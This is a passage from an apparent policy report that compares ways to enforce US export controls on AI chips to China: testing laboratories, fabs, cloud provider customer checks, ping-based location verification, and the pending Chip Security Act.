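Neither BIS nor Nvidia appears to have publicly named a laboratory that has done the testing, and no laboratory appears to have published results. BIS should know which laboratories are involved, because exporters must give it each one's name and address. Kessler testified that the Commerce Department had sent Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. Without figures for chips tested and certificates refused, outsiders can't tell whether the laboratories have found any problems or how thoroughly they have tested.

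China's position on the laboratories is also unclear. Reuters attributes the import limits to concern about dependence on American technology and reports no complaint about American laboratories handling the chips. Chinese buyers might still have doubts about chips tested there. China's internet regulator had already questioned Nvidia in 2025 about alleged back doors in the H20, before any rule required an American laboratory to test the chips.

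### Buyers with empty offices

The strongest public criticism of the H200 licences concerns the customers rather than the chips. The New York Times investigated New Matrix, a Chinese company that the US government had cleared to build H200s into AI servers. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), the Turkish version of the report, describes the company's registered address in Beijing as an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The company was 17 months old, and the building's directory did not list it.

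New Matrix's ownership raised more serious questions. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), an English summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that Chinese corporate records link two of the company's main owners to companies with ties to Wise Road. The United States put Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm, under trade restrictions in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. In September, the newspaper had found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker under similar restrictions.

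An empty office doesn't prove that a company is a front or has received any chips. BIS responded that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks, and an Nvidia spokesman argued it would make no sense for China's military to depend on American technology. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, questioned whether the Commerce Department or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure that buyers followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

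No laboratory test could resolve these doubts. A test can confirm what a chip is, but an H200 bound for New Matrix would give the same readings as one bound for a hospital. Nor could a test predict whether an honest buyer would later resell the chip or rent out its computing power. The laboratory's role ends at shipment, and BIS relies on other licence conditions to address those risks, including physical security at the buyer's site and checks on remote users by cloud providers. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* in February 2026 that American policy was sending mixed signals about how far the government would go to influence what happens "beyond the point of shipment".

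The laboratories also test only some of the chips sold to China. Reuters reports that some H200s reached China through intermediaries and indirect routes, and that by late October sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight of them, about three times the price a year earlier. Chinese companies have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful, comply with the export rules and apparently do not need this kind of licence. That is five times the number of H200s reported to be in Hong Kong.

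## Packaging and testing compared with chip fabs, cloud providers and location checks

A plant or laboratory that handles a chip before export can determine what the chip is but can't track it afterwards. A government could instead focus on the fabs that make the dies, the cloud companies that rent out finished chips, or checks of where chips are after export. Researchers have studied all three more closely than packaging plants, and in early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing a law based on location checks.

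### What a review of 20 mechanisms found

The broadest comparison is the 2026 review by Ansari, who collected hardware proposals from compute governance papers published since 2022 and merged those that overlapped, which left 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working in practice. Some mechanisms have two ratings because they have an easy version and a hard version.

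- **Currently deployable:** cloud billing records, classification of computing jobs when users cooperate, rough monitoring of electricity use, analysis of trade data, physical inspection, cloud companies' power to refuse customers, export controls, and licences that rely on developers' own reports.
- **Near-term**, which means engineering work but no basic research: customer identity checks, location checks that use software, chip registries, remote attestation with existing commercial hardware, and fuller control of the supplies that fabs need.
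- **Requires R&D:** counters on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, guarantee processors, off-switches and remote disablement.
- **Speculative:** training runs that start only when several governments sign, and networking limits built into the chip.

Where sources disagreed, Ansari used the more cautious rating. The ratings are still one person's reading of published work, without a survey of experts, and chip companies may have made unpublished progress. The ratings also measure only whether somebody could build a mechanism, so a high rating doesn't mean it would catch anyone. Export controls are in the top group, although smugglers regularly get around them.

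None of the 20 mechanisms is specific to packaging or testing plants. Ansari mentions packaging once, as a stage at which a state might compromise a whole production run. Several mechanisms would need such a plant's help, since somebody has to record each chip's number or install its keys, but the review does not discuss where this would happen. Other work is only slightly more specific. Sastry and colleagues listed assembly and test firms among the companies that could help track chips, and Shavit mentioned the plants after the fab mainly as a weak point. This lack of attention isn't evidence that packaging plants are unsuitable, but the comparison below has to combine studies that were not designed for it.

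Ansari also warns that the hardest mechanisms may not be ready in time. Governments can require new hardware in AI chips because only a few companies make the chips, but that advantage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and about 2036 in the optimistic one. On-chip mechanisms would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so work that began in December 2026 would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. That would be too late in the pessimistic scenario but in time in the optimistic one. The scenarios are rough, partly because experts disagree about China's progress in chips. Ansari cites one assessment that Chinese chipmaking is generations behind and another that recent Chinese chips are approaching parity with Western designs.

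For a packaging plant, the warning applies mainly to added security dies and enclosures. A registry could start with identifiers manufacturers already write into many chips.

### Fabs

Advanced fabs easily meet the "few sites" test. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making chips at 14 nanometres or below in 2023, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were making the most advanced logic chips. Enforcement at fabs would also cover more chips than enforcement at packaging plants, because every chip needs a die but some, such as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, don't use CoWoS packaging. Fabs in China are a gap in both cases.

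A fab also controls features that are hard to change later. It prints the circuits, so a security circuit on the processor die would be present in every copy. If the fab does the wafer test, it can also give each die its first identity. It can count production accurately too. A standard wafer holds about 60 dies of the size used in Blackwell. Nvidia ships roughly 72,000 Rubin GPUs a month, each with two large dies, which would take 2,400 wafers even if every die worked. An ordinary production lot is 25 wafers, enough for at most 750 GPUs. Hiding a large number of AI chips would therefore mean hiding several lots, and the fab tracks every lot to find manufacturing faults.

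The main weakness is that a fab may not know who its real customer is or what the finished package will contain, as the Sophgo case showed. It also cannot see later sales.

Proposals for monitoring fabs rely more on expert judgement than on trials. Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues consider monitoring new fab construction technically ready, and think satellite images and electricity records could verify that a fab had shut down. Wasil and colleagues believe inspections inside fabs need some further research but no fundamentally new technology. Ramiah and colleagues would regulate production the way governments regulate drug factories, with rules for each stage of manufacturing. Satellites and electricity meters can show that a fab is operating, but they can't distinguish AI chips from phone chips, so an inspector would still need the production records.

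Companies have some experience of following chips out of the fab. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older practice in which employees watched a production run, travelled with the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This was expensive and open to abuse, and would be hard to repeat for millions of chips.

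An outsider can check a fab's count against its purchases of materials and against the number of dies the packaging plant receives. The second comparison is most useful when different companies own the two plants. For many AI chips, TSMC both fabricates and packages the chips, so one company would supply both numbers.

Existing fabs are harder to avoid than any other stage because a new fab needs machines that very few companies make and that governments already control. Pressure on fabs can also backfire. Ansari reports a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls speed up the rival country's own industry, while very loose ones let evasion continue. The model is abstract, but China's investment in its own fabs fits the prediction about strict controls.

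### Cloud providers

Cloud providers rent out computing power and keep the hardware in their own data centres. They already record most of what a regulator would ask for, because they need it to bill customers and detect fraud. The records cover the type and number of chips, the hours each customer uses them, how the chips are connected, and the electricity and network capacity they use. Providers also routinely refuse service and close accounts.

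#### Customer checks and the law

Customer checks, known as "know your customer" or KYC, come from banking. A cloud provider would verify the renter's identity, who ultimately owns and runs the company, and what the computing is for. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which a provider would also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. If an H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a month, which would be hard for a provider to overlook.

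The 2023 US executive order on AI would have made some of this compulsory. It called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, reports when foreigners trained large models, and reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as proof that a government can administer such duties. This overstates the case for the identity checks, since the Commerce Department had proposed rules for them in 2024 but had not finalized them.

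No general federal duty of this kind appears to have replaced the order. The duties that remain are narrower:

- BIS restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres under its rule of November 2026.
- Licences for H200 exports to China require checks on remote users.
- The EU AI Act puts duties on developers who train models above its threshold, rather than on the cloud companies that serve them.

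Congress may add to these, as one of the bills it is considering covers remote access by Chinese AI companies. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology identified cloud rental as a way around chip controls.

#### Recognising a training run

A workload classifier is a program that guesses what kind of job a computer is running without reading the data. It learns from past jobs to recognize patterns of activity. Training a large model, for example, keeps processors and memory busy and moves a lot of data between chips. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on records such as MIT's Supercloud dataset identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using indicators including power use, network traffic, processor activity and memory traffic.

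That result is encouraging but limited, because the users were not trying to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the method against people who were. Even with honest users, 95% accuracy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are training runs the regulator cares about, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag nine or ten of those training runs and about 50 of the other 990 jobs. Only about one flag in six would be correct, and an official would need billing records or a conversation with the customer to tell which ones were.

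Accuracy also falls when a customer spreads training over several providers, since each provider sees only the part it runs. Providers would have to share information to work out the total, and privacy law and competition make them reluctant to do that.

#### How the cloud does on the five tests

Cloud providers do best on the third test because they can observe how chips are used, which a fab or packaging plant cannot. They do worse on the other tests. A handful of large companies own much of the capacity, but many smaller firms, often called neoclouds, now rent out GPUs. An outsider can compare bills with electricity use but can't easily check what a job did without intruding on the customer's privacy. Switching to another provider, perhaps in another country, costs much less than replacing a fab or a packaging plant.

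Coverage is the most serious problem, because chips a company buys for its own building never appear in a cloud provider's records. A regulator might find a large private site from its electricity use, but this is a rough signal. Ansari notes that training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. The GPUs in two modern 72-GPU racks can draw more than that. Electricity use also looks similar for AI and other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and nobody has published the rate of false alarms.

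### How many chips go missing

Location checks are meant for chips that are exported legally and later diverted. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 alone was about 140,000. If both figures are right, smugglers moved over 310,000 chips in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total, but the apparent increase could also come from differences in method.

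Tavenner's article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Feldgoise explains that prosecutions and journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum for the total. Researchers then have to estimate how much smuggling remains undetected. If the undetected share is 50%, the total is twice the known amount, and if it is 90%, the total is ten times the known amount.

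Known cases show that one buyer can account for a large volume of chips. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million went to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that was already under American scrutiny.

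In all these cases the chips could have passed normally through a well-run packaging plant. According to Feldgoise, a chip may go from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it could be diverted at each sale. A packaging plant's records would help an investigator identify a chip that somebody had found, but the investigator could not use them to discover that a chip was missing.

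### How a location check works

The most promising way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. As in remote attestation, a trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, but here the server is at a known place and measures how long the reply takes. The signal has to travel both ways and cannot go faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within t milliseconds is at most 150 × t kilometres away.

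If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It therefore can't be on the Chinese mainland or Hainan, the nearest large part of China, which is about 2,000 kilometres away. A reply in 30 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be nearby on a slow connection or up to 4,500 kilometres away. The check therefore works best with servers close to where the chips should be. Signals in optical fibre travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom in a straight line, which is another reason to have servers nearby.

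*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, concludes that software-based location verification is feasible and relatively cheap. According to Ansari, the paper estimates that it would require several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That would be about $2 for each of the estimated 450,000 smuggled chips, excluding the larger cost of investigating chips that fail the check.

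This method depends on the chip's signing key, which is set up at the factory. If somebody extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each GPU by small differences in its hardware instead, and re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests. A testing plant would be a natural place to take the first fingerprint, though fingerprinting would have to work on hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

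The second is a registry of the chips that should respond to location checks. A missing reply might mean that a chip is in China, has broken, or is in a data centre with no outside connection. Without a registry, a regulator wouldn't know that a reply was missing. IAPS recommends combining location checks with a central chip registry for similar reasons.

### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips*, a CSET report from 2026. Tavenner summarises the five groups of methods they considered:

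- physical inspections
- inspections in which the owner mails in the chip
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and the timing method above, which they call ping-based location verification

Of the methods assessed, only physical inspection and ping-based verification were judged to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

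The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost-effectiveness of physical inspections and ping-based verification. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. Because the result was the same in every scenario, it probably doesn't depend on one doubtful assumption. However, a simulation can't reveal problems its designers left out, and no regulator has run a large ping-based system that could be used to check the result. CSET also says ping-based verification has serious limitations, and would keep inspections for following up suspicious results.

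Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* takes a more practical approach, listing checks that policymakers could introduce in about a year, including on-site and video inspections. CSET's criteria are stricter. A video inspection might still be useful for a low-risk buyer, but a government that expects deception should give more weight to CSET's finding about security.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* questions whether location is the right thing to measure. A GPU in Singapore, for example, could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. This is a good reason to combine location checks with cloud customer checks. It is a weaker argument against location checks themselves, because a GPU that should be in Singapore but turns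 up in Shenzhen is suspicious whatever it is computing.

### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to make such checks compulsory. The original bill would have required advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to have "chip security mechanisms" before export. Exporters would also have had to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS asked whether technical controls inside chips could replace enforcement by institutions, and whether foreign buyers would continue to trust American technology.

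Later drafts of the Chip Security Act are more flexible. In the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic on-site audit, and the Commerce Department chooses which to require. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a writer with no legal background, quotes this version. *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based location signals.

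These options would provide very different levels of assurance. A ping tests a claim about a chip's location, while a company attestation only records the claim, as a packager's statement about transistors does. If the department accepted attestations, the law could take effect without officials learning where any chip was. Rehman also points out that a "periodic" audit need not be random, and an operator who knows the date can prepare for it.

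The deadlines in the committee version are longer than in the original:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 with the committee's deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a first security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Require reports of suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
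| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, up to two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The committee version also allows, but does not require, the department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. This record would be close to the chip registry that location checks need. Rehman thinks it should be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. The lack of a requirement is probably the most important gap for anyone interested in packaging plants, because a compulsory record would give the government a reason to ask who first records each chip's identity.

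#### Can Nvidia do it?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In a separate letter, trade associations argued that the technology needed years of further review. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that prototypes already work on Nvidia's H100 and that the associations had set an impossible condition by asking for proof at global scale before any deployment. It also notes that the bill bars the government from requiring kill switches, which addresses one of Nvidia's main public objections to chip controls.

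Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia was more positive in private. In an interview MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026, he recalled that the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) quotes him as adding that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

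A supporter's memory of a private conversation would be weak evidence by itself, but other evidence supports it. The CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Foster is a physicist who has designed chips, and Reuters's 2025 article *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reports that independent experts said tracking technology was readily available. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays two sources' claim that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way across its data centres. Alphabet controls those buildings, though, so its experience doesn't show how well tracking would work if the chips' owner wanted to falsify their location.

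Nvidia went further in December 2025, when it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neocloud customers outside the United States to adopt the software, which can track processors for US government audits. The company would probably not require this if it thought tracking was infeasible. But a monitoring tool for willing customers may not work against a dishonest one. If Fleet Intelligence is closer to inventory management than to a timed check, CSET's doubts about security would apply to it.

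Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports industry concern that tracking could drive foreign buyers away, and describes BIS as extremely short of resources. That shortage matters as much as the technology. If a million chips were on the system and 1% failed to respond for innocent reasons, BIS would have to ask about 10,000 chips with very few officers in Asia.

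#### Where the bill stands

In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Support grew in the autumn, which Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) connects with the investigations of Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

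On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the three bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and that leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. The Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text could change its options and deadlines.

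The other two bills also affect the alternatives in this comparison. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and cover Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and give those countries 150 days to align their rules. Congress is preparing to act on fabs, cloud access and location together, but none of the three bills appears to give packaging or testing plants a specific role.

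Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, told the committee that any chip that leaves the United States "should be tagged". Most AI chips don't start out in the United States, because TSMC packages them in Taiwan. The committee version of the Chip Security Act accounts for this by covering re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. If the department chose a key-based mechanism, companies would have to install the keys before those shipments. That would make the back-end plants part of the system even though the law doesn't name them.

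### The alternatives on the five tests

| Test | Packaging and testing plants | Fabs | Cloud providers | Location checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few sites | Yes for advanced packaging, no for testing | Yes, fewer than two dozen below 14 nm in 2023 | A few large companies and many small ones | Several dozen servers, but chips in any number of buildings |
| Every relevant chip passes | Most foreign-designed AI chips; not those packaged in China | Every die, except from fabs outside the regulator's reach | Rented chips only | Only chips with suitable keys and a connection |
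| Can measure or alter what matters | Finished product, memory, speed, keys | Die design, first identity, wafer count | Customer, hours used, type of job | Rough location |
| An outsider can check | Yes, by X-ray, retest and comparison with the fab's count | Yes, through materials and the packager's count | Partly; privacy limits what an outsider can see | Yes, by repeating the ping or visiting |
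| Costly to go around | High for advanced packaging, lower for testing | Highest | Low | Depends on protection of the key and on follow-up |
| Best evidence so far | A US rule in force since 2025, without published results | Expert judgement and industry practice | Existing billing systems; 95% accuracy with cooperative users | Prototypes on the H100; CSET's simulations |

Fabs have the most good entries, but the importance of each test depends on the problem. If a government's main fear is secret production, fabs should come first, because nobody can make an AI chip without one and other counts of chips can be checked against the fab's. Fabs should also come first under a treaty that limited the total number of chips.

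Cloud providers are the strongest candidates for enforcement when the concern is how people use computing power. A government that wants to know who is training very large models can start with the providers' existing records, without new hardware or access to a foreign factory. This approach suits domestic regulation. Ansari rates cloud records as highly useful for that purpose but of limited use for a treaty.

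Location checks are the strongest candidate for countering smuggling. They are the only one of the four options that can promptly show that a privately owned chip has gone to the wrong country, and CSET's work provides better evidence of their cost than exists for any packaging plant proposal.

The case for making packaging plants the main enforcement point is that they are the first place where the processor, its memory and its identity are together. For the most advanced chips, there are also about as few of these plants as there are fabs. During packaging, someone could discover that ordinary-looking dies are being made into a restricted AI chip, as the dies TSMC made for Sophgo were. A regulator mainly worried about disguised products, or about chips entering a registry under the wrong description, would have good reason to start there.

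### Using the stages together

Most of the measures are more useful when another stage supplies missing information. Suppose a distributor in Southeast Asia buys 200 GPUs. The fab's records list the ID numbers of the 400 processor dies. The packaging plant's records show which two dies and which memory stacks are in each GPU, and the testing plant adds the grade and the public key. The seller records the distributor as the first owner. A year later, 160 of the GPUs respond to a location check from the expected country and 40 do not respond.

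An inspector can now ask the distributor about 40 specific GPUs. If one of them later appears in a Chinese data centre, the inspector can use its die numbers to trace it to this sale. Without the earlier records, the inspector would not know where the GPU came from, and without the location check, nobody would have asked the distributor about the GPUs for a year, or perhaps ever.

The 160 GPUs that responded might still be training a model for a Chinese company that rents them over the internet. Only the company operating the GPUs can find that out, by checking its customers. None of these checks would cover a batch of wafers left out of the fab's records, unless the packaging plant's count exposed the omission.

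Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more generally that "any single point of control will be circumvented", and calls for governments to rely on several layers. The smuggling estimates support that view. But more layers cost more money and create more places where sensitive data can leak, and they help only if somebody connects their records. In the example, five companies and a government agency each hold part of one GPU's history, and no US rule now in force appears to require any of them to combine the parts.
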